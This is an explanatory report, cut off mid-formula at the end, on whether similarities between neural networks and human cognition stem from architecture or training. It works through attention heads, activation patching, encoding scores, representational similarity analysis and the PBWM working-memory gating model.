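# Architecture or training: where similarities between artificial neural networks and human cognition come from

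## What counts as architecture, as training and as resemblance

An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through many simple units linked by connections of different strengths. These strengths, called weights, start out random, and during training an algorithm adjusts them until the network performs some task. Researchers who look inside trained networks sometimes find mechanisms that resemble ones known or proposed to exist in the human brain. The resemblance may come from the network's design or from what it learned, and it is often hard to tell which.

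A study of working memory, the small set of items that a person holds ready for the task in hand, shows why it is hard to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on a version of a memory test that psychologists give to people. Theories of the brain explain success on such tests by gates, which let some information into memory, keep the rest out, and later control what comes out again. The transformer had no built-in memory gates, but after training it behaved much as a gated system would. When the team simplified the training task until it no longer required gates, none formed. This suggests that training mattered, but Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in the first version of the paper, had already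 argued that the transformer's design makes it a good candidate for learning gates. So the design contributed something even though it contained no gates, and estimating how much requires first deciding what belongs to the design.

### Architecture, training and inductive bias

In this report, architecture means everything about a network that its designer fixes before training: its parts, their connections and the operations they perform. Training means adjusting the network's weights using data and an objective. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, divide a typical study in nearly the same way, into a learning problem, an architecture and a training algorithm. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on altered states of consciousness, divides the learning problem further into the training data and the objective function.

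The data are the examples. The objective is usually a number, the loss $L$, that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the right ones. The learning rule turns the loss into changes of the weights, most often by gradient descent:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and any other adjustable parameters, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. The rule changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and it contains no terms for memory or gates.

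Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose and gradient descent does not change. They include both architectural choices, such as the number of layers, and training choices, such as the learning rate and the length of training. Yang and Wang advise neuroscientists to avoid conclusions that depend heavily on hyperparameters, and to document any such dependence that remains.

Target encodings, the forms in which researchers write down the right answer, are harder to classify. For a picture of a handwritten 7, the target can be the integer 7 or a list of ten probabilities with all the weight on 7. The encoding is part of the objective, so it counts as training here. But the researcher picks it by hand, and someone who picks a target that already looks like brain activity may get a brain-like network for that reason alone, even if nothing in its wiring is brain-like.

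The remaining term is inductive bias. Data alone seldom single out one solution. Suppose a learner has seen that 1 goes with 2 and that 2 goes with 4, and has to predict what goes with 3. A learner that assumes a straight line will answer 6, and one that assumes repeated doubling will answer 8. Both assumptions fit the examples perfectly. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, use "inductive bias" for whatever lets a learner prefer one solution to another independently of the data. There is a stricter definition in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025), which builds on the computer scientist Tom Mitchell and treats prediction as a deduction. The inductive bias of a learning algorithm $A$ is a minimal set of assumptions $B$ such that, for every input $x$,

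$$(B \wedge D \wedge x) \vdash A(x, D)$$

The assumptions $B$, the training data $D$ and the input $x$ together logically entail the algorithm's prediction. In the example, $D$ holds the two pairs, $x$ is 3, and $B$ is the assumption that the rule is a straight line, so the prediction is 6. Nobody can write down $B$ for a large network, and in practice people use the term more loosely, for any feature that makes some solutions easier to learn than others.

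Many inductive biases are built into the architecture. A convolutional layer, which scans an image with one small set of weights, favours local patterns that can turn up anywhere in the picture. But Battaglia and colleagues also mention biases that come from training, through weight decay (a penalty on large weights), training curricula and the optimisation algorithm. So showing that a network had a bias towards gates doesn't establish that the architecture produced them, because the bias could have come from training.

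These terms let us distinguish a built-in mechanism, which the designer puts into the architecture before any training, from a learned mechanism, which the architecture permits but which appears only after training. Mixtures of the two are common. For example, a designer can build in a gate, and the network can learn during training when to open it.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary of the past along with it. Write $x(t)$ for the input at step $t$ and $h(t)$ for the activity of the network's units. Leaving out a constant term, the update is

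$$h(t) = f\big(W h(t-1) + U x(t)\big)$$

$W$ holds the weights between the units, and $U$ holds the weights from the input to the units. The function $f$ is a simple nonlinearity, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The same $W$ and $U$ apply at every step.

Under this equation, a network with a single unit can behave in different ways depending on $W$. Suppose $U = 1$ and the input is a 1 followed by zeros. With $W = 1$, the activity stays at 1, so the unit retains the input. With $W = 0.5$, the activity runs 1, 0.5, 0.25, and the memory fades. With $W = 0$, the activity drops to 0 at the next step, and the memory is lost. The architecture is the same in all three cases, and training determines the value of $W$.

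Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which does without recurrence. It represents each token (a word, a piece of a word or some other symbol) as a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and moves information between positions by attention. The component that does this is the attention head. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors for that token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at the available positions, and returns a mix of their values in which better matches weigh more:

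$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps them from growing so large that learning stalls. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. In transformers that predict the next token, a mask hides later positions from each token.

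Suppose there are three tokens, *red-shirt*, *blue-shoes* and *shirt?*, and keys and queries have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. Training has produced the keys (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), in that order, and the query at *shirt?* is (4, 0, 0, 0). The values have two entries, one for red and one for blue.

| Token | Query times key | Divided by 2 | $e$ to that power | Weight | Value |
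|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *red-shirt* | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.79 | (1, 0) |
| *blue-shoes* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | (0, 1) |
| *shirt?* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | (0, 0) |

The output is (0.79, 0.11), mostly red. With the query (0, 4, 0, 0), it becomes (0.11, 0.79), mostly blue. Tripling the original query to (12, 0, 0, 0) raises the weight on *red-shirt* above 0.99. The head uses the garment to find the colour, so it would work just as well if the shirt were green. Neuroscientists call this kind of memory role-addressable, because one can retrieve an item by its role, whatever the item is. The attention formula is architecture, but the matrices that produce such well-matched keys and queries come from training. With random weights, a key would match the right query only by accident.

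The head's output then has to go somewhere. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer as a running sum. Each position has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's own embedding (its initial list of numbers). Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. For a transformer that consists only of attention layers, and with $x^{(l)}$ for the streams on entry to layer $l$, this gives

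$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \sum_{i} \text{head}_i\big(x^{(l)}\big)$$

In the example, the head would add its mostly red output to the stream at *shirt?*, where a later layer could read it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless another layer removes it. The stream is part of the architecture, but the network learns how to use it during training. *Talking Heads*, a study of two trained language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them.

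The two architectures give a learner different starting points on a memory task. A recurrent network has to compress everything it will need later into $h(t)$. A transformer can access any earlier token in its input, so the difficulty is selecting the right information, not retaining it. This is one reason Traylor and colleagues, who looked for a human-like mechanism in a transformer, also call transformers "obviously bad models of human sequence processing".

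### Behavioural, representational and mechanistic resemblance

The claim that a network does a task the way people do can mean at least three things. Behavioural resemblance means similar outputs and errors. Representational resemblance means similar patterns of internal activity, and mechanistic resemblance means similar causal steps from input to output.

A schoolchild and a pocket calculator both give 42 for 17 + 25. If the child sometimes forgets to carry the one and gives 32, their behaviour differs, because the calculator never makes that mistake. But even if their answers always matched, an observer could not tell from them whether the calculator works in tens and units. The same problem arises with trained networks. Song, Yang and Wang (2016) point out in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* that optimisation specifies the desired output but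 not how the network produces it, so they treat trained networks as a source of hypotheses about mechanism.

Similar internal activity is some evidence of a similar mechanism, but does not establish one. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) reports that the early layers of networks trained to recognise objects contain representations resembling those of early visual cortex. This resemblance is representational. A network can carry information that plays no part in its answer, so a claim about mechanism needs an intervention such as patching. Patching copies activity from one run of a network into another to test whether that activity causes the output.

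In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing any information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns its representations and the procedure that transforms them, and the implementational level concerns the physical machinery. The three kinds of resemblance correspond only roughly to these levels. Behavioural resemblance bears on the computational level, but matching answers on a set of test items is weaker evidence than it may seem, since two systems can agree on those items and differ on others. Representational and mechanistic resemblance both belong to the algorithmic level, the first concerning the representations and the second the procedure. None of the three concerns the implementational level, where an attention head is arithmetic on a chip, whatever its keys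 and queries do. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) nevertheless holds that work on the computational and algorithmic levels can yield insights that transfer to the brain.

### The brain's side of the comparison

Most of the comparisons that follow concern executive function, the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, such as updating working memory, switching between tasks and resisting distraction. People can hold only about three or four items in working memory, and researchers still argue about what sets the limit. The most relevant brain regions here are the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In the computational models that Soni and colleagues draw on, separate clusters of prefrontal neurons, called stripes, serve as separate addresses in memory. The basal ganglia and the thalamus together trigger input gates,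 which control what enters memory and at which address, and output gates, which control which stored item guides the response.

Michael Frank, a neuroscientist who helped develop this theory, gives an example in the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Carney researchers show that large language model AIs can reproduce mechanisms*. A text message asks for a dinner reservation, mentions that Mary is gluten free, and asks for groceries. Input gating stores the dinner separately from the groceries. When it is time to choose a restaurant, output gating retrieves Mary's diet but not the shopping list.

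The question of design or learning also applies to the brain, whose circuits are shaped by both evolution and experience. According to *Deep Learning in Science*, it is not yet well known which brain processes emerge from optimising a cost function (a biological counterpart of the loss), which from other kinds of self-organisation, and which from genes that lay down structure in advance. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesise that the brain does optimise cost functions, and that these differ across brain areas and over development. Models of gating combine built-in structure with learning. Soni and Frank (2024), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, start from a given circuit of prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, and use reinforcement learning (learning from reward) to adjust how the circuit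 uses its gates.

Evolution is itself a kind of optimisation, so its counterpart in a network can be training as well as architecture. Yang and Wang propose using trained networks to study how the brain evolved. They suggest that if a certain objective and certain constraints lead to a brain-like network, these may hint at the pressures under which the brain evolved. Training then stands in for evolution at least as much as for learning in a lifetime, so if a mechanism appears in a network only after training, it does not follow that people have to learn it.

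It also matters whether a study compares its network with a brain or with a model of one. Vision researchers often show the same images to a network and to an animal or a person, record the brain's activity, and compute an encoding score, which measures how well the network's activity predicts the brain's. Soni and colleagues recorded no brain activity. They compared their transformer with computational models of frontostriatal circuits, the loops that join the frontal cortex to the basal ganglia. Their result therefore bears on people only if those models describe the brain accurately, and the evidence for that comes from separate experiments, a fair number of which they cite. If the models turned out to be wrong about the basal ganglia, the transformer's resemblance to them would no longer count as evidence that it resembles the brain.

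## How experiments separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training

To find out whether a resemblance comes from a network's architecture or its training, researchers change one and keep the other fixed. The smallest experiment that varies each in turn measures two architectures before and after training. The scores below are invented and could stand for any measure, from 0 to 1, of how closely a network resembles the brain.

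| | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Architecture B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Difference between A and B | 0.15 | 0.05 | |

Training adds 0.30 to A and 0.40 to B, or 0.35 on average. Using A instead of B adds 0.15 before training and 0.05 after it, or 0.10 on average. The choice of architecture therefore makes a clear difference to untrained networks and hardly any to trained ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that one factor's effect depends on the other. Averaging hides the interaction, so the averages don't justify concluding that training matters three and a half times as much as architecture.

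Because architecture and training interact, there is more than one way to divide a difference in scores between them. Trained A scores 0.45 more than untrained B. If we first replace B with A and then train A, we attribute 0.15 of this difference to the architecture and 0.30 to training. If we first train B and then replace it with a trained A, we attribute 0.40 to training and only 0.05 to the architecture. Both calculations are correct, and the scores give no reason to prefer either order.

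Interactions can be much stronger than this. In the one-unit recurrent network of the previous section, memory depended on the weight $W$. If the designer fixes $W$ at 0, training cannot give the network a memory. If $W$ is adjustable but starts near 0, the network has almost no memory until training raises $W$. Since the memory needs both an adjustable weight and training, it makes little sense to ask which of them it comes from. It is more useful to ask what training adds to this architecture and whether it would add the same to another.

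Even then, the answer depends on what the researcher chose to compare. If B had been much worse, architecture would have looked more important. The difference could also have shrunk because of a limit on the scores. If noise in the brain recordings kept every score below about 0.5, both trained networks would score near that limit no matter how different they were internally.

### What each comparison can show

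The untrained column of the table gives the baseline, the part of a score that requires no learning. This part can be large. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) note in *Contravariance Theory* that untrained networks with successful architectures often predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. A trained network's score is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline. But a low baseline doesn't show that the architecture is unimportant, because an architecture can contribute by making a mechanism easy to learn, and this effect appears only with training.

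A task control keeps the architecture fixed and changes the task. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) describes an example from work by Jarvis and colleagues, in which a small network has to sort four points into two classes. The coordinates $x$ and $y$ follow the exclusive-or rule: a point belongs to the first class if exactly one of the two is "on", so no straight line in the $x$–$y$ plane separates the classes. A third coordinate, $z$, also separates them, by a distance $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is large, the network learns to classify the points by $z$, using two hidden units. When $\Delta$ is small, it learns to use four hidden units, one for each point. The architecture is the same in both cases, so the change in the task must have caused the change in mechanism.

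How the task had this effect is less clear. The original explanation was a race, in which the solution that the network learns faster wins. Whittington and Dorrell obtained the same result from how much energy each solution uses. So a task control can show that the task matters without showing why. It can also mislead if the changed task is easier overall or has shorter inputs, because the researcher has then removed more than the intended demand.

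The reverse comparison is to train different architectures on one task. Whittington and Dorrell report that recurrent networks trained to remember arbitrary sequences learn to keep the items in separate slots, much as the prefrontal cortex seems to. On the same kind of task, recurrent networks with an added external memory instead learn to keep track of a position in the sequence, as the hippocampal formation, a memory region deep in the brain, tracks an animal's position by adding up its movements. Here architecture clearly affects the solution. In most such comparisons, though, the architectures differ in several ways at once, including how well they do the task. Yamins and Nayebi point out that networks that perform better also tend to fit brain data better, so an architecture may look brain-like simply because it is good at the task.

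Researchers also need many seeds, meaning training runs that differ only in their random starting point. In the invented example, trained A beats trained B by 0.05. If ten runs of A gave scores anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60, that difference could be luck. Networks with identical hyperparameters can also arrive at qualitatively different solutions, as *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) showed. Repeated runs help researchers tell stable features from accidental ones. For the networks in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the units behind the slow theta rhythm stayed largely separate from the rest across runs, while the way the faster rhythms shared units varied. The proposed explanation is that the task constrains theta more tightly. But the task may not require even a feature that appears in every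 run, because all the runs share a learning rule with its own biases.

Measurements during training show when a resemblance appears. If a brain-like pattern is there long before the network can do the task, success at the task cannot explain it. If the resemblance and task performance increase together, they may be connected, but much else in the network changes over the same period. Comparisons between architectures also depend on when training stops, because one architecture may learn faster than another. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, stopped each network shortly after it reached a set error for its task, so that they compared networks of roughly equal skill.

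### Patching

To find out how a trained network produces its answers, which these comparisons don't show, researchers intervene on the network's internal activity, most often by patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect. The clean input leads to the answer under study, and the corrupted input leads to a different one.

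The attention head from the previous section can serve as an example. Suppose the clean input is *red-shirt*, *blue-shoes*, *shirt?*, with the answer red. In the corrupted input, *shoes?* replaces *shirt?*, so the answer is blue. Assume that *shoes?* and *shirt?* have the same key and value, so only their queries differ.

1. Run the network on the clean input and save its activity, including the query at the last token, (4, 0, 0, 0).
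2. Run it on the corrupted input. The query is now (0, 4, 0, 0), and the head's output is (0.11, 0.79), mostly blue.
3. Run the corrupted input again, but overwrite the query with the saved one and let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the outputs. The head now returns (0.79, 0.11), mostly red, although the input still asks about the shoes.
5. Repeat with other components.

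The result shows that the query determines which garment's colour the head retrieves. Patching the value at *red-shirt* would have changed nothing, because that value is the same in both runs. The value still matters, since the head copies the colour from it, but detecting this would require a corrupted input with a different colour, such as *green-shirt*. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two inputs. In their example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activity from a sentence about the Louvre locates the parts that handle the landmark, and patching in activity from an Italian translation locates those that handle the language.

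The direction of the copying also matters. Copying clean activity into a corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activity into a clean run, called noising, tests whether the answer depends on it. If the output requires both of two components, restoring one in a corrupted run doesn't help, because the other is still wrong, but corrupting one in a clean run ruins the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, and corrupting one has no effect. Real transformers can have this kind of redundancy, because some attention heads take over when researchers disable another head. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, one study found that such backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so a researcher who relied on noising would have underestimated the original head's importance.

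*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to six billion parameters, that results can also change with the choice of measure and the method of corrupting the input. Some methods seem to push the network into states it would never reach in normal use.

Patching can give good evidence for a mechanism, but it doesn't show where the mechanism came from. An untrained network helps little, because it gives no correct answers to restore or break. A task control is more useful. Researchers train the same architecture on two tasks, then use patching to look for the mechanism in both sets of networks. If they find it after only one task, training on that task was needed to produce it.

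### Encoding scores and representational similarity analysis

Researchers who have brain recordings usually compare patterns of activity, which is easier than comparing causal steps. For an encoding score, let $x$ be the activity of one layer of the network for a given stimulus, and $y$ the response of one recorded neuron to the same stimulus. Researchers use most of the stimuli to fit a set of weights $w$ and a constant $c$, which give a prediction

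$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + c$$

They then test the prediction on the remaining stimuli. A common score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the neuron's average response. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the prediction does no better than always guessing the average.

Two systems can get a high score without sharing a mechanism. For example, one program might add numbers by looking up the sum in a table, and another by adding digits and carrying. If each stores the sum somewhere, a linear mapping will predict one stored value perfectly from the other, and the score will be 1. Yamins and Nayebi accept that a flexible mapping can pick up whatever variables two systems share. They doubt that this fully explains the match in vision, where early layers match early visual areas and late layers match late ones. This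 ordering makes mere overlap less plausible, but it is still evidence about representations, not about causal steps.

Encoding scores can also be too low. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of one network on the same data, with different seeds. Linear mappings between the same layers of different copies were only moderately accurate, even though such copies should match well. The cause was the nonlinear function at the end of each layer. The copies were almost linearly related just before that function was applied, but less so after it. A mapping that undid the nonlinearity and then reapplied it predicted better and was also better at telling one layer from another. A much more flexible mapping, a seven-layer network, predicted about as well but blurred the differences between layers. For real brains,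 Thobani and colleagues propose finding the strictest type of mapping that still works between two animals of the same species, then using it to compare the network with the brain.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain without fitting a mapping between them. For each pair of stimuli, researchers measure how different the network's two activity patterns are, and they do the same for the brain. They then correlate the two lists of differences. The method doesn't require matching units with neurons, but it is sensitive to how many units carry the same information, which may not matter for the task.

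Yamins and Nayebi prove that redundant copies of units can make representational similarity analysis (RSA) rate equivalent networks as very different. For example, suppose a system has two units, one active for red things and one for circles. A red circle gives the pattern (1, 1), a red square (1, 0) and a blue circle (0, 1). By squared distance, the red circle differs from the red square by 1 and from the blue circle by 1, and the red square differs from the blue circle by 2. If a second system has ten copies of the colour unit, these differences become 1, 10 and 11. The correlation between the two lists of differences is only 0.58, even though the systems carry exactly the same information and a linear mapping would predict either from the other without error.

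RSA can also produce the opposite error, making systems look similar when they compute differently. If one compared only their stored sums, the two adding programs would score as well on RSA as on an encoding score. Huang and colleagues point out that recurrent networks with similar representational geometry can carry out different computations, because the computation lies in how activity changes over time. They therefore compared the rules by which activity evolves from one step to the next.

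### Why unlike systems might converge

If brains and artificial networks do share mechanisms, the reason may be that few mechanisms can perform the task. Under the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2021, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. For example, a system can remember one colour for a second in many ways. A unit can hold it, pass it along a chain, or let it fade slowly enough that a trace survives. Many of these schemes stop working if the system has to remember the colours of four garments and update any of them at any time.

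Yamins and Nayebi turned a version of this idea into theorems. They measure the difficulty of a task, for a given layer, by the smallest number $m$ of units whose nonlinearity a network must use to solve it. Suppose that the activity of two networks agrees up to a linear mapping and a constant, both at this layer and at the next. If the layer of the first network has $d$ units, then

$$\text{fraction of its units with a counterpart in the second network} \geq \frac{m}{d}$$

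With 100 units, the theorem guarantees counterparts for at least 80 if the task requires 80, but for only 5 if it requires 5. Another theorem shows that agreement at a late layer alone implies agreement at the earlier ones. It assumes that the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that they have no redundant units, and that training hasn't led to certain exceptional settings of the weights. Yamins and Nayebi call testing these assumptions a key task for future work, and speculate that evolution makes brains minimal because unneeded activity uses energy. In transformers, individual units match within the attention and feedforward parts of a layer, but the residual streams match only up to a linear mapping.

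Huang and colleagues tested the principle on 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 seeds for each task in each condition. The tasks included remembering the latest of a series of signals and comparing two pulses across a delay, and the team made them harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. On harder tasks, activity evolved more similarly across runs, and the networks also behaved more alike on unusually long trials. Their weights, however, became less alike, so the principle held for the dynamics, which are closer to a mechanism, but not for the wiring. This is encouraging for comparisons with brains, whose wiring nobody expects to match. But all of these networks belonged to one simple type, so the convergence between seeds doesn't show that a transformer and a brain would converge.

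In interpretability research, which studies the insides of trained networks, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2020. Their universality hypothesis is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even on different tasks. The evidence that Yamins and Nayebi review supports a loose version of it. Independently trained vision networks share some individual features, and language models of different depths have similar representations at corresponding relative depths. But individual neurons often differ. Models from the same architectural family also resemble each other more than models from different families do, which suggests that architecture has an effect even where networks converge.

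### Why one task can have many solutions

Philosophers of mind use the term multiple realizability for the possibility that physically different systems have the same mental state or perform the same function. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch, for example, both keep time but use different mechanisms. Whittington and Dorrell raise the corresponding problem for neural networks. Many architectures can approximate any function, so in principle they could solve a task with any algorithm, and there needs to be a reason why they would arrive at the brain's. Whittington and Dorrell think that they often do, and attribute this to a poorly understood bias towards simple solutions and a few constraints that brains and networks can share, such as limited energy and firing rates that cannot go below zero.

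There is a good illustration of the problem in Qian and Pehlevan (2026), *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*. Their network receives one number and has to reproduce it after a delay. Even this task has a vast range of solutions, so they asked which ones are cheapest:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\;\; \mathbb{E}\int_0^\infty \|x(t)\|^2\,dt \;+\; \lambda\left(\|W\|^2 + \|b\|^2\right)$$

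The integral is the total activity over time, $W$ and $b$ are the recurrent and input weights, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights relative to the penalty on activity. The network must also give the right answer at the end of the delay. When $\lambda$ is very large, the best solution holds the number in a single persistent pattern, like the one-unit network with $W = 1$. When $\lambda$ is very small, good solutions pass the number through a long chain of patterns, which start weak and grow until recall. Ordinary gradient descent, started from small weights, finds something close to the persistent pattern.

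A brain under pressure to limit its activity might use something more like the chain. A network trained without that pressure would then miss the brain's mechanism, even if its task and wiring diagram were right. A penalty on weights or activity is part of the training objective, so two networks can learn the same task and still be trained differently. In the networks trained to limit activity, the largest patterns of activity were not the ones that most influenced the output. Encoding scores and RSA could therefore miss the important patterns if they mostly reflect the large ones.

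Researchers can also search directly for unusual solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that linearly predicts that of earlier networks. The later networks still solved the tasks, but they kept information in constantly changing patterns, whereas the usual networks settled into stable states. Some also did better on difficult tests outside the training conditions. Changing only the random seed would be unlikely to produce these solutions.

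These results are consistent with the contravariance principle, which predicts many solutions for easy tasks, since Qian and Pehlevan made theirs deliberately minimal. But psychology's memory tests are also fairly simple, so the principle gives little reason to expect networks to converge on one solution to them. If a network trained on such a test develops a brain-like mechanism, the task alone probably doesn't explain it. Other explanations worth checking are an inductive bias, in the architecture or in gradient descent, and a comparison that was too easy to pass.

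In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that the most useful lessons of deep learning for the study of human learning concern the problems that networks learn to solve, and that describing their units and connections reveals little about what they do as learners. His evidence is that one method, gradient descent towards known targets, works across very different domains once someone has found the right problem to pose. Language models learn to predict missing words, image generators learn to predict the noise added to a picture, and game-playing systems learn to predict how promising a position will turn out to be, using their own later estimates as targets.

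Rothschild also grants that architecture matters a great deal. He thinks that visual recognition is feasible to learn only with something like a convolutional structure, and that attention heads shape what language models learn. His argument is therefore mainly about which level of description suits a theory of human learning, and architecture could still have a large effect on the mechanism inside a network. His examples can't settle how large that effect is, because the breakthroughs he describes paired new learning problems with particular architectures and don't show how much either would have achieved without the other.

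## Working-memory gates built in by design

A person who hears a door code and then walks past a row of house numbers has to remember the code and ignore the house numbers. If someone then calls out a new code, it should replace the old one at once. These demands conflict because making a memory more resistant to distraction also makes it harder to update. Neuroscientists and engineers have both designed networks that handle this conflict with a gate, which controls whether new information replaces what is in memory.

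A minimal gated memory follows the rule

$$m(t) = g(t)\,x(t) + \big(1-g(t)\big)\,m(t-1)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the input at step $t$, $m(t)$ is the content of the memory, and $g(t)$ is the gate, which ranges from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). Suppose the memory starts at 0, the code is 5, two house numbers follow, and then the code changes to 7.

| Step | Event | Input | Gate | Gated memory | Memory with the gate fixed at 0.5 |
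|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | House number | 9 | 0 | 5 | 5.75 |
| 3 | House number | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3.88 |
| 4 | New code | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5.44 |

No fixed gate value can do this. At 0.5 the memory blends codes with house numbers, at 1 it always holds the latest number, and at 0 it never stores anything. The gate has to change from step to step, but the equation doesn't specify what changes it. *Cognitive Control*, an introductory essay on memory gating, calls this the homunculus problem: a theory of control shouldn't rely on a little person in the head who already knows when to open the gate.

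### The PBWM model

*Making working memory work* (O'Reilly and Frank, 2006) attempts to replace the little person with a learning mechanism. Its model, the prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory model (PBWM), draws on an older theory of movement. When someone considers a movement, neurons in the premotor cortex represent the plan, but their activity is too weak to trigger the movement. The basal ganglia normally inhibit the loop between thalamus and cortex that would amplify this activity. If the striatum, the input structure of the basal ganglia, lifts the inhibition, the movement is carried out. PBWM uses the same mechanism in the prefrontal cortex to control memories instead of movements.

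The process has five steps:

1. An input, such as the colour of a shirt, briefly activates the superficial layers of the prefrontal stripes.
2. Each stripe has its own Go and NoGo units in the striatum. Go units push its gate open, and NoGo units keep it closed.
3. If there is more Go than NoGo activity, the thalamus triggers lasting activity in the stripe's deep layers, and the new colour replaces the old content.
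4. Otherwise the stripe keeps what it had, and the input fades.
5. At recall, a second set of gates lets the content of one stripe through to the output.

In the equation, every stripe $i$ has its own memory $m_i$ and gate $g_i$. If the first gate opens for shirts and the second for shoes, the network can answer a question about the shirt by reading out stripe 1, so its memory is role-addressable.

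Before training, the weights into the Go and NoGo units are random, so the gates open at unhelpful moments. The model improves them through a signal that stands for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The signal is a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward $r$ that the network receives and the reward $\hat{r}$ that it expected:

$$\delta = r - \hat{r}$$

If the predicted reward is 0.4 and the actual reward is 1, $\delta$ is 0.6, and a burst of dopamine strengthens the connections that recently drove Go activity. If no reward arrives, $\delta$ is −0.4, and a dip in dopamine strengthens NoGo activity instead. A reward for correct recall may arrive many steps after the network stored the item, so the model tags the synapses involved in recent gating, and dopamine changes the tagged synapses as well as the active ones.

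O'Reilly and Frank tested the model on tasks that require several memories with different lifetimes. In one, called 1-2-AX, the network receives a stream of digits and letters. If the last digit was a 1, the target is an A followed by an X, and if it was a 2, the target is a B followed by a Y. The network has to keep the digit for a long time while repeatedly replacing the letter. If it had only one memory address, storing the A would erase the 1.

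Another task, SIR-2, has two separate store instructions and two matching recall instructions, which come in any order with distractors in between. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021) explain in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* that PBWM learned to put the two kinds of item into separate stripes and to read out the right one. They add that models without selective gating policies cannot solve the task. Because this claim is about the policy, it doesn't rule out that a network without built-in gates could learn to behave as if it had them.

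The comparison networks were recurrent networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the gradients for gradient descent. They included a simple recurrent network, much like the one in the first section, and an LSTM, which has gates of its own. O'Reilly and Frank reported that PBWM compared favourably with them on 1-2-AX and other memory tasks, an achievement for a model whose gates learn from reward alone. But PBWM differs from a simple recurrent network in its learning rule as well as its wiring, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in performance came from the gates. In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, Soni and Frank also point out that earlier PBWM studies used only discrete items and never gave the model more of them than it had stripes to hold.

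### What is designed and what is learned

Soni and Frank's version of PBWM makes it easy to separate the two, because they specify which connections can change.

| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Separate stripes, each with its own gates | Designed |
| The effect of Go and NoGo activity on a gate | Designed; these weights stay fixed |
| Lasting activity after a gate opens | Designed |
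| Which inputs open which gate | Learned from reward |
| Which stripe to read out at recall | Learned from reward |
| How to turn stored activity into the right answer | Learned from known correct answers |

The gate is therefore a built-in mechanism, and the policy for using it is a learned one. Soni and Frank measure the policy for a stripe by comparing the total weights into its Go and NoGo units:

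$$\alpha = \left[\frac{\sum \text{Go} - \sum \text{NoGo}}{\sum \text{Go} + \sum \text{NoGo}}\right]_+$$

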